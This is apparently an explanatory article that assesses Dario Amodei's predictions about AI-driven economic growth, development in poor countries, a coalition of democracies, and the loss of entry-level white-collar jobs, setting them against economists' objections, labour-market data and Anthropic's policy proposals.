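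Readers on the forum LessWrong made the opposite objection to Amodei's 2024 essay, that he was too cautious. One asked why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade, when it could design much better AI and vastly expand the supply of energy and computing power. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to keep improving but thinks limits other than intelligence will matter more as it does. An Anthropic employee in the discussion gave 30–40% odds that far more radical technologies, such as nanotechnology and probes that copy themselves across space, would arrive within Amodei's five to ten years. If they did not, the employee, who expected powerful AI, thought the essay described roughly the 80th percentile of outcomes, which makes it an optimistic scenario.

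## The predicted gains in growth, poverty and government

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei turns from medicine to poverty, growth and politics because a new cure helps only the people who can get it. He is less confident about these topics because, he argues, invention depends heavily on intelligence, while an economy also depends on what people will accept and may be too complex for anyone to plan.

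### The growth forecast and how it changed

Amodei expects powerful AI to raise growth by speeding up research, manufacturing, supply chains and finance. In January 2026 he wrote that his 2024 essay had suggested that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.)

In 2024 Amodei had applied the 20% growth figure only to developing countries, and he called it a "dream scenario", not what would happen by default. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions, made with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers". The other half would come from new technology spreading on its own, as mobile phones did in Africa. His precedent was the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. He gave no growth forecast for rich countries,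 but suggested in a footnote that their productivity growth could rise by much more than one percentage point a year.

The difference matters because a poor country can grow very fast by adopting machines and methods that already exist, while a rich country mostly has to wait for someone to invent new ones. East Asia's record is decent evidence that India could grow at 10%, but hardly any that America could. Speaking in India, Amodei also said that AI could lead to 10% growth in the developed world and that India still had a lot of catch-up growth to come, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*.

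| Annual growth | Output after ten years | Years to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 1.3 times | 25 | World average in the 20th century |
| 4.3% | 1.5 times | 16 | United States, third quarter of 2026 |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7.3 | Bottom of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 5.0 | Anthropic's fastest scenario |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 3.8 | Top of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2.6 | Usual threshold for "explosive" growth |

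*Eureka all day long* puts world growth at 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 and 1.9% by the end of the 19th century. Growth has therefore sped up before, but only by one or two percentage points over a century. Amodei's range implies a much larger jump within a few years.

Others forecast even faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on growth of 30% a year or more, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

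### The American economy in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3% over a year. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and statisticians revise them. Part of this growth came from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

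Output per hour of work is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already transforming ordinary work, this growth rate should be rising. But it doesn't refute Amodei either, because his forecast starts from powerful AI, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

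### Why many economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, gets a very small effect from a simple formula:

gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating soon × saving on each task.

According to *Productivity growth*, an online explainer, he assumes that AI can affect about a fifth of American work tasks and that companies can profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, or 5% of all tasks. If AI makes those tasks about 15% cheaper, the economy gains roughly 0.75% over a decade. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, expects about twenty times as much, with AI adding 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.

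Acemoglu estimated the near-term effect of much weaker AI, so his inputs are too low for powerful AI. But even much higher inputs don't easily produce Amodei's figures. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks 80% cheaper. Total costs fall by 40%, so the same resources produce 1.67 times as much. Spread over ten years, that adds only about 5% a year to growth. To sustain growth of 10–20%, AI would have to keep lowering costs every year, mostly by speeding up invention.

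The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years takes growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) lists five things that Moll thinks would all have to go right. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, and AI would have to improve itself through automated research. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and total demand would have to absorb the extra output. Finally, the world would have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident that derailed trust and investment.

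METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the condition about automated research is already partly met. The condition about spending looks harder to meet. If software becomes nearly free and people don't want much more of it, they will spend the savings on things like childcare and housing, and slow growth in those sectors will hold back the economy. Moll also suspects that people in AI extrapolate from their own industry to everyone else's. Amodei did this when he predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.

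There is also a historical reason for caution. Harford (2025) observes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economist in the late 1960s could have made a good case that growth was about to double. More people were going to university, computers were helping to design better computers, and the internet was on the horizon. But American growth slumped after 1970.

### The case for explosive growth

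In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) makes the opposing case from a much longer stretch of history, noting that world growth has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because an economy can spend its extra output on chips that run more AI workers, which don't have to be raised or schooled.

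Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that rapid automation could raise output sharply. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out a roughly tenfold increase in growth rates. This conclusion is fairly modest, since an outcome that hasn't been ruled out can still be unlikely.

Even full automation doesn't guarantee 20% growth. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, from a philanthropic funder, gives a formula for an economy in which machines do all the work:

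growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per unit of machinery) − depreciation.

An economy grows by 7.5% a year if people invest a quarter of its output, its machines produce half their own value each year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. For growth to reach 20%, the machines would have to produce their full value each year. Better technology might well achieve this, but growth would then depend on how fast factories could build more machines, and extra thinking helps with that only indirectly.

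*AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in a model built by Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated just 30% of economically useful tasks, a result that surprised Epoch's own researchers. This seems to conflict with the bottleneck formula, under which making 30% of the work instantaneous multiplies output by at most 1.43. Timing probably explains part of the difference. A 43% gain is about 20% a year over two years but only 3.6% a year over ten. Much of the dispute about growth is therefore about diffusion, the speed at which companies put AI to use.

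Clark, one of Anthropic's leaders, is closer to the economists on that question. He expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Nolan. Data from the payments company Ramp support him so far. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%.

Estimates differ widely even among people who take full automation seriously. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives explosive growth a 65% chance if AI automates the vast majority of today's tasks, while the other gives it 10–20%. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a world in which AI can completely replace human workers. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than in a world where AI only helps workers, with a median difference of 2.6 points. RAND treats this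 as an upper bound, and it would still leave a rich country's growth well below 10% a year.

Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026 without saying which was most likely. In the mildest, AI has about as much effect as the internet. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and economic growth is twice the normal rate. In the fastest, growth reaches 15% a year and unemployment is far above that of a typical recession. The underlying model covers only what the economy can produce, not whether people who have lost their incomes could still buy it, which is a serious omission in the fastest scenario.

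### Poor countries

Amodei is most hopeful about health. He thinks perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Vaccination campaigns have already eliminated smallpox, and some new tools would need much less organisation than existing ones. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers from treating each new infection, and altered mosquitoes could spread through the wild population by themselves.

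His economic goal is much more demanding. He writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a person, output would reach about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. So the claim holds only if growth lasts the full ten years and the population stays the same size. He also says much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current US level of $75,000 a person. To do that in ten years, a country would need to start from about $12,000, and India, for example, is far below that.

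Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, objects that Amodei does not deal seriously with the historical, political and institutional barriers that have held poor countries back through earlier technological revolutions. This is a little unfair, because Amodei does discuss corruption and weak institutions, though he doesn't explain how AI would overcome them. Good advice may not be what governments lack, since they have been able to read about East Asia's export-led growth for decades and many have not managed to copy it.

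AI could also make it harder for poor countries to catch up with rich ones. Many countries escaped poverty by selling the products of cheap labour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz warn that labour-saving technology threatens to reverse those gains, and that winner-takes-all markets favour countries that are already rich. Amodei accepts that automation is a problem for countries that have not yet industrialised, and leaves economists and policymakers to solve it.

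### A coalition of democracies

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself. It can help either side in a conflict, and it seems well suited to propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. Eventually even the most hostile governments would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

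He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The British writer Richard D. North (2025) replies that the programme was a disappointment and that the nuclear stand-off outlasted it.

Critics also think the plan is dangerous. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it goes against America's own security interests. He thinks the coalition would be racing to build something that nobody knows how to control, so winning would not help. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #86*, Amodei's scenario describes what people could do with powerful AI if they had already solved this problem and had years of relative normality in which to use it.

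Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a mostly admiring review, calls the plan "woefully under-specified". A clever AI does not produce military superiority until someone builds new weapons, which would take time and probably require the Pentagon to change how it buys them. Rivals would see this coming, and the review asks whether an open plan for lasting American dominance could itself start a war. The danger seems greatest before the coalition has secured its lead, when a rival might decide it is better to fight now than later.

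Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, given how the United States has used its own military power. The January 2026 essay it was criticising does propose firm limits on how democracies use AI, and rules out using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. But it also raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, which gives autocrats less reason to trust the coalition's offer.

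### Fairer courts and better public services

Amodei hopes that AI could make the law more impartial in democracies. Legal standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment" are too vague for ordinary software, so people have to interpret them, and people are biased. AI can make such judgements in a repeatable way. He thinks AI could assist judges and watch for violations of people's rights, but he doesn't suggest replacing judges. A biased system used in every court would repeat its bias in every case. Amodei answers that researchers could examine the inside of an AI model for hidden bias, which they can't do with a judge.

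He also imagines AI helping citizens find common ground and helping each person get everything the government legally owes them. North welcomes the help with benefits but doubts the value of consensus. He sees politics as a way for people with conflicting aims to live together without violence, even when they don't agree, and suspects that an AI's sensible compromise would attract no more support than centrist parties do now. Helping people get what they are owed looks the most achievable of these ideas, because they already have a legal right to it.

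Amodei admits in a footnote that the pace of change he predicts is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". Arena Magazine doubts that American institutions would keep up with that pace. AI can suggest endless reforms of healthcare or military purchasing, but people have done that for decades, and the political will to enact them has been missing. Amodei's argument is weakest on this point, since many of the gains he predicts depend on legislatures and agencies acting within a few years.

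### Meaning without paid work

If AI eventually does nearly all valuable work, people will need both an income and something to live for. Amodei thinks income is the harder problem. He expects people to remain useful for a while after powerful AI arrives, especially in physical work, but thinks the present economic system will eventually stop making sense. He thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be a small part of the solution. He also mentions an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, and says nobody has yet imagined the answer well.

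He is less worried about meaning. He says that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, which earn nothing, and believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships. He says hunter-gatherers might have thought modern life pointless because it involves so little hunting.

The philosopher Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, quotes this comparison and still wonders whether automation will bring an "irreparable loss of value". The comparison suggests that later generations can flourish without the old activities, but it doesn't show that the last hunters lost nothing. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, makes a similar point about work. A surgeon who gives up surgery may find other good things to do, but they don't replace what surgery meant in that surgeon's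 life. By contrast, the director of a Cambridge University institute argues in the Financial Times' *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* that fears of lost meaning rest on fallacies.

The disagreement matters for policy. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind explains that if work matters only for the money, a basic income can replace it, but if work provides meaning that nothing else can, governments may need to guarantee jobs as well. That would be awkward for liberal governments, which are supposed to stay neutral about what makes a life good.

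## The warning about entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei expects paid work to eventually lose its central place, but his best-known warning is about the next few years and people at the start of their careers. It includes two numerical forecasts, one for junior office jobs and one for unemployment across the economy, which need to be tested separately.

### What Amodei told Axios

Axios interviewed Amodei in May 2025, the week after Anthropic released Claude 4. It reported that he said AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". He meant jobs in technology, finance, law, consulting and similar professions.

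Both numbers come from the reporters' summary, not a direct quotation, and Amodei gave no probability for either. In his own words, he described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

The article also describes how the losses might happen. Employers would stop creating new jobs and stop filling jobs when people leave, and then start replacing existing workers with AI agents. If so, graduates who can't get a first job would suffer early, and the problem would appear in hiring figures before it appeared in layoffs.

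Amodei left out the unemployment figure when he restated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and a few paragraphs later that half of them would be "disrupted". The second word is weaker, because a disrupted job may have changed without disappearing, so almost any outcome could fit it. He also wrote that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had missed the range of one to five years.

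### Half of junior jobs and 10–20% unemployment

The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, or 4.0% of the labour force, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official figures. The labour force was therefore about 172 million.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 6.9 million | – |
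| 10% | 17.2 million | 10.3 million |
| 20% | 34.4 million | 27.5 million |

Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would probably not by itself raise unemployment even to 10%. Official statistics have no category for such jobs, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes about 62% of workers, or roughly 103 million people, as knowledge workers. If one in ten of them had an entry-level job, and half of those people lost their jobs and found no other work, about five million more people would be unemployed and the rate would rise to 7%.

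Unemployment could reach 10% in this way only if one in five knowledge workers held an entry-level job, and 20% only if more than half did. For unemployment to reach the upper end of Amodei's range, AI would therefore also have to displace many experienced workers or cause a wider slump.

Half of the junior jobs could also disappear with little effect on unemployment if young people took other work, stayed in education or gave up looking, since the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are actively seeking a job.

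### How labour markets absorbed earlier machines

Amodei's January essay starts with farming, where machines took over the work in stages. Better ploughs made farmers faster at part of the job and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over some tasks entirely, but farmers could do more of the rest. Combine harvesters and tractors eventually did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now a few per cent do. Their descendants worked in factories and later in offices.

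The middle stage depends on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, not less. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker who concentrates on the other 10% can produce ten times as much. Whether the job survives then depends on how much more of the product people buy:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = growth in the amount sold ÷ growth in output per worker.

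If AI makes workers ten times as productive, employment stays the same if customers buy ten times as much. It falls by 70% if they buy three times as much and doubles if they buy twenty times as much. People might well want ten times as much software, but they are less likely to want ten times as many tax returns.

### Why Amodei thinks AI is different

Amodei says AI could follow the same pattern, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it" for four reasons.

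One of Amodei's concerns is speed, and his example is how quickly AI took over coding. Farming shrank over generations, so the adjustment happened largely through farmers' children choosing other work. A change that takes five years is too fast for that. He accepts that speed alone doesn't prevent an eventual recovery, but he expects it to make the transition unusually painful.

He also points to how broad AI's abilities are. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general skills. If a machine took over only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two, but AI may affect all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei therefore calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". Much of his case for lasting job losses depends on this point, because in the past displaced workers could move into new jobs.

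Another reason is that AI seems to advance from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models, for example, went from mediocre coders to strong ones to very strong ones. Amodei worries that AI will affect people of lower intellectual ability in every field, rather than people with one outdated skill. Retraining would do little for these people, who he fears could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

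But this argument doesn't fit entry-level jobs very well. A first-year lawyer is usually as able as a partner but less experienced. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Clark says that Anthropic now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Inexperience is easier to fix than a lack of ability, provided that employers still hire beginners.

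Finally, AI companies can repair weaknesses quickly. When a machine makes widgets but can't load itself, the person who loads it still has a job. AI companies look for such gaps after every release, collect tasks that expose them and train the next model on those tasks. For example, later image generators improved on early ones that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw many people had assumed was permanent. This method should work best on tasks that are easy to score, so gaps in judgement or in dealing with people may last longer.

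### Objections and replies

#### The "lump of labour"

Many economists suspected Amodei of committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any job a machine does is lost to people. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that companies tend to hire more people when they become more productive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

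Amodei agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed, but he claims that AI could do the additional work too. The history of lamplighters doesn't address this, because electric light could not do the jobs that lamplighters moved into. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Jerome Powell, while he was chair of the US central bank, described the usual pattern of lost and new jobs and then said "This may be different". Huang's argument seems sound while companies still need people to expand, but weaker the closer AI gets to Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

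#### Slow diffusion

Companies may take many years to use what AI can already do. Amodei allowed for this delay when he said the change in junior jobs could take up to five years, which is longer than he expects powerful AI to take to arrive. He expects new firms to help older ones adopt AI, or to replace the older firms that don't adopt it.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is less sure that adoption will be quick. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, he said large companies must first reorganise their data and give the models the necessary background, according to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. They must do this work before they see much benefit. New firms could avoid some of the reorganisation, but they would still need to win customers, licences and trust, and five years is a short time in which to do that.

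#### Physical work

Amodei expects manual jobs, which AI can't do from a computer, to "buy some time" for people who move into them, though not much. He says that machines already do much of this work, and that AI will speed up the design of robots and then control them.

The forecast ends in May 2030, however, so some time may be enough. Anthropic's economists leave highly capable robots out of their scenarios for 2030, in which demand for electricians, nurses and builders rises as AI makes design and planning cheaper. The harder problem is that a 45-year-old analyst may not be able to become an electrician quickly, or may not want to.

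#### The human touch

Some customers may prefer a person even when AI is better at the task. Amodei is less certain about this objection, but he doubts that this preference could protect enough jobs. AI already handles a lot of customer service, and many people say AI is more patient than a therapist. His sister felt that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy.

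The investor Mark Cuban argues that AI doesn't understand the consequences of its actions, while an employee knows what would get them fired, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic首席经济学家：短期内AI不会取代大量工作岗位* (2026). He also thinks people are better at reading a room. These seem to be good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they protect managers' jobs more than those of the trainees who prepare their documents.

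#### Comparative advantage

Economists have long known that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or 100 advertisements, and a person can write one report or half an advertisement. In the time each takes to write one advertisement, the AI could write ten reports and the person only two. It therefore makes sense for the person to write advertisements and the AI to write reports.

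The person will have work, but perhaps at a terrible wage. An hour of the person's work saves the AI only 18 seconds. If an hour of AI time costs $10, the person's hour is worth five cents. If the AI needs 20 seconds to explain the task, hiring the person isn't worthwhile. This is Amodei's point when he says that small transaction costs could rule out the trade and that wages could be very low.

His reply depends on AI time being cheap. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $10,000, the same person would be worth $50 an hour. Comparative advantage could therefore protect people for as long as computing power stays scarce relative to its uses, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on what they earned.

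### Young workers so far

The best-known evidence for Amodei's warning is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in the same firms. In the first version, from August 2025, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way.

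For half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear in five years, their number would have to fall by about 13% a year. The Stanford result is a decline, as Amodei predicted, but of about 5% a year, and only for the most exposed occupations.

A March 2026 study for Anthropic by Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations where people actually use Claude to automate tasks, but young people had become less likely to start jobs in those occupations. The monthly rate fell by about half a percentage point, while the rate in less exposed occupations stayed at around 2%, according to TechInformed. On average, the rate in the exposed occupations was 14% below its 2022 level. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different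 ones or gone back to study.

The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. SIEPR thinks AI may be part of the reason. McCrory points out that American employers have hired and fired very little since 2022, which hurts people looking for a first job most, with or without AI. None of these studies can fully separate the effects of AI from those of low hiring.

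Anthropic's own hiring is more direct evidence, though the company is very unusual. Since early 2025, junior employees have fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical knowledge.

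These shares could have fallen even if the number of juniors did not. The company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical teams also tripled, a team of 100 with 21 juniors became a team of 300 with 42, so the number of juniors doubled. A company that isn't growing would have had to cut junior jobs for their share to fall as much. Researchers quoted by The Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The newspaper noted that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November.

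### The labour market as a whole

In July 2026, McCrory posted a long essay on the social network X concluding that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. He compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that official data showed no worsening for the more exposed group relative to the other.

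The wider labour market was healthy too. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and employment among people aged 25 to 54 was close to its highest level in decades. Job advertisements for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025 and had risen more than the average for other jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

McCrory's explanation is that AI mostly makes skilled people more productive. In the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks, he found no occupation in which Claude systematically handled every task. People with more expertise in a subject also succeeded more often with Claude and recovered better from its mistakes, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). If Claude were good enough on its own, their expertise should matter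 less.

The comparison of unemployment rates can miss the group Amodei warned about, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked has none. McCrory does accept that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened.

AI could also affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower than the comparison with other occupations would predict, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing at least $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

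In those results, wage growth fell most for service workers and for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was no significant effect for top earners. This is odd given McCrory's statement to the Harvard forum that the main users of AI are highly paid and highly skilled. Low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could look like an effect of AI. The study is therefore stronger evidence that there was no general loss of jobs by 2025 than that AI was already holding down wages.

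In the most recent official figures, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also revised September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. The jobs and unemployment figures come from different surveys and can disagree for a month or two, but a fall in unemployment to 4.0% is not the start of a rise to 10%.

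### How Amodei's framing changed, and where his colleagues differ

In May 2026, Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event on financial services with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he used the Jevons paradox to explain how people might keep their jobs (Fortune, 2026). If AI does 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time, and they become about ten times as productive.

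This was less of a reversal than it looked, because his January essay had already described the same effect as the middle stage of automation, before machines do nearly everything. This time he emphasised that stage, speaking to an audience of potential customers. Fortune objected that the adjustment might come too slowly to help the workers affected, and that a larger market for legal services could benefit partners while first-year associates lost their work.

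A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He gave no new figure or date. His first warning had been about a shock within five years, and by June he was also asking whether the labour market would ever recover.

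Clark seems to agree with much of this. He says that what has happened to junior hiring at Anthropic will hit the wider economy hard. McCrory is more cautious. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of two million conversations with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted the study's findings with Amodei's warning, and McCrory said only that the future was uncertain. In July, he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

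McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because McCrory's ends in July 2027 and Amodei's in May 2030, and McCrory accepts that AI that automates research could lead to a different outcome. But the two disagree about what AI is now. McCrory describes a technology that makes skilled people more valuable, while Amodei describes one that is becoming a substitute for people in general. Lichtenberg argues that substitution at the pace Amodei describes should already have shown up in McCrory's data.

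Anthropic's three published scenarios are also closer to McCrory's view, since only the extreme one puts unemployment outside its historical range. That scenario assumes that AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people. Some economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment. When Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August, the typical answers implied unemployment of about 5% in 2030. About one person in ten held views that matched the extreme scenario.

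Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labour economist, goes further than McCrory. She told Platformer that much of the panic about jobs is overblown, and she rejects the idea of a permanently unemployed class because it discounts the resilience of American workers. Her view is a reasonable lesson from history, but Amodei argues that this resilience has depended on workers having other work to do that machines had not taken over.

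### What would settle the forecast by May 2030

For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by an average of about 245,000 a month over the 42 months from November 2026. For unemployment to reach 20%, the number would have to rise by about 655,000 a month. The rise might not be steady, since companies often cut jobs suddenly in a recession, and Axios described a change that would come almost overnight.

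An unemployment rate of 10% would not alone confirm the forecast, since the rate reached that level in 2009 because of a financial crisis. To attribute the rise to AI, unemployment would need to grow faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others, preferably while the economy kept growing. McCrory suggests watching for that divergence and for a fall in the value of human expertise when people work with AI agents. If experts did no better than beginners with the same agent, employers would have much less reason to pay for experience.

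Amodei never gave a starting figure for his forecast about junior jobs. A fair test would be to count the people in their first few years of work in the most exposed office occupations in May 2025, and check whether that number had halved five years later. Payroll records like those used at Stanford could show this. A fall of 15–20% would be serious for the people affected, but the forecast would still be wrong by a wide margin.

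Low unemployment would count against his larger number, but labour force participation matters too. It was 61.8% in November 2026. If it fell by one percentage point because young people had given up looking for work, about 2.8 million people would leave the labour force without being counted as unemployed.

If there were full employment in 2030, it would be reasonable to conclude that Amodei had greatly overestimated the danger, although this would not strictly refute him, because he said "could".

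### The proposed remedies

Amodei's first proposal, in the Axios interview, was a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token.) He pointed out that the tax was against his own financial interest.

In January 2026, Amodei imagined AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion a year, so it would take more than 20 years to raise the trillions of dollars that Axios suggested were possible. A basic income of $1,000 a month for everyone in the US aged 16 or over, about 278 million people, would cost $3.3 trillion a year, and the tax would pay for less than 3% of it.

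McCrory sees another purpose for a token tax, which he compares to taxes on carbon or tobacco that discourage people from overdoing things that harm others. A company that replaces a worker saves the wage but doesn't cover the worker's lost income or any benefits paid afterwards, so it may automate more than is good for society. But a tax on every use of AI would also discourage uses that help workers. McCrory's team is separately studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He said he did not know whether this was possible.

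In January, Amodei added some voluntary measures. Companies could use AI to do more with the same staff, move employees to new roles and perhaps keep paying them long after their work had lost its economic value. He also asked rich people to give more away. He thought a problem this large would eventually require government action, including progressive taxes, and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

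The most detailed plan is Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which the company published with Amodei's June essay. The framework sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
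| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, and possibly a basic income or a public fund with stakes in AI |

Wage insurance pays people part or all of the difference when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Someone who goes from $80,000 a year to $50,000 might receive some of the missing $30,000 for a limited time. This gives people a reason to start a new career soon instead of waiting for their old one to return. American evidence suggests it increases employment enough to pay for itself, but Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

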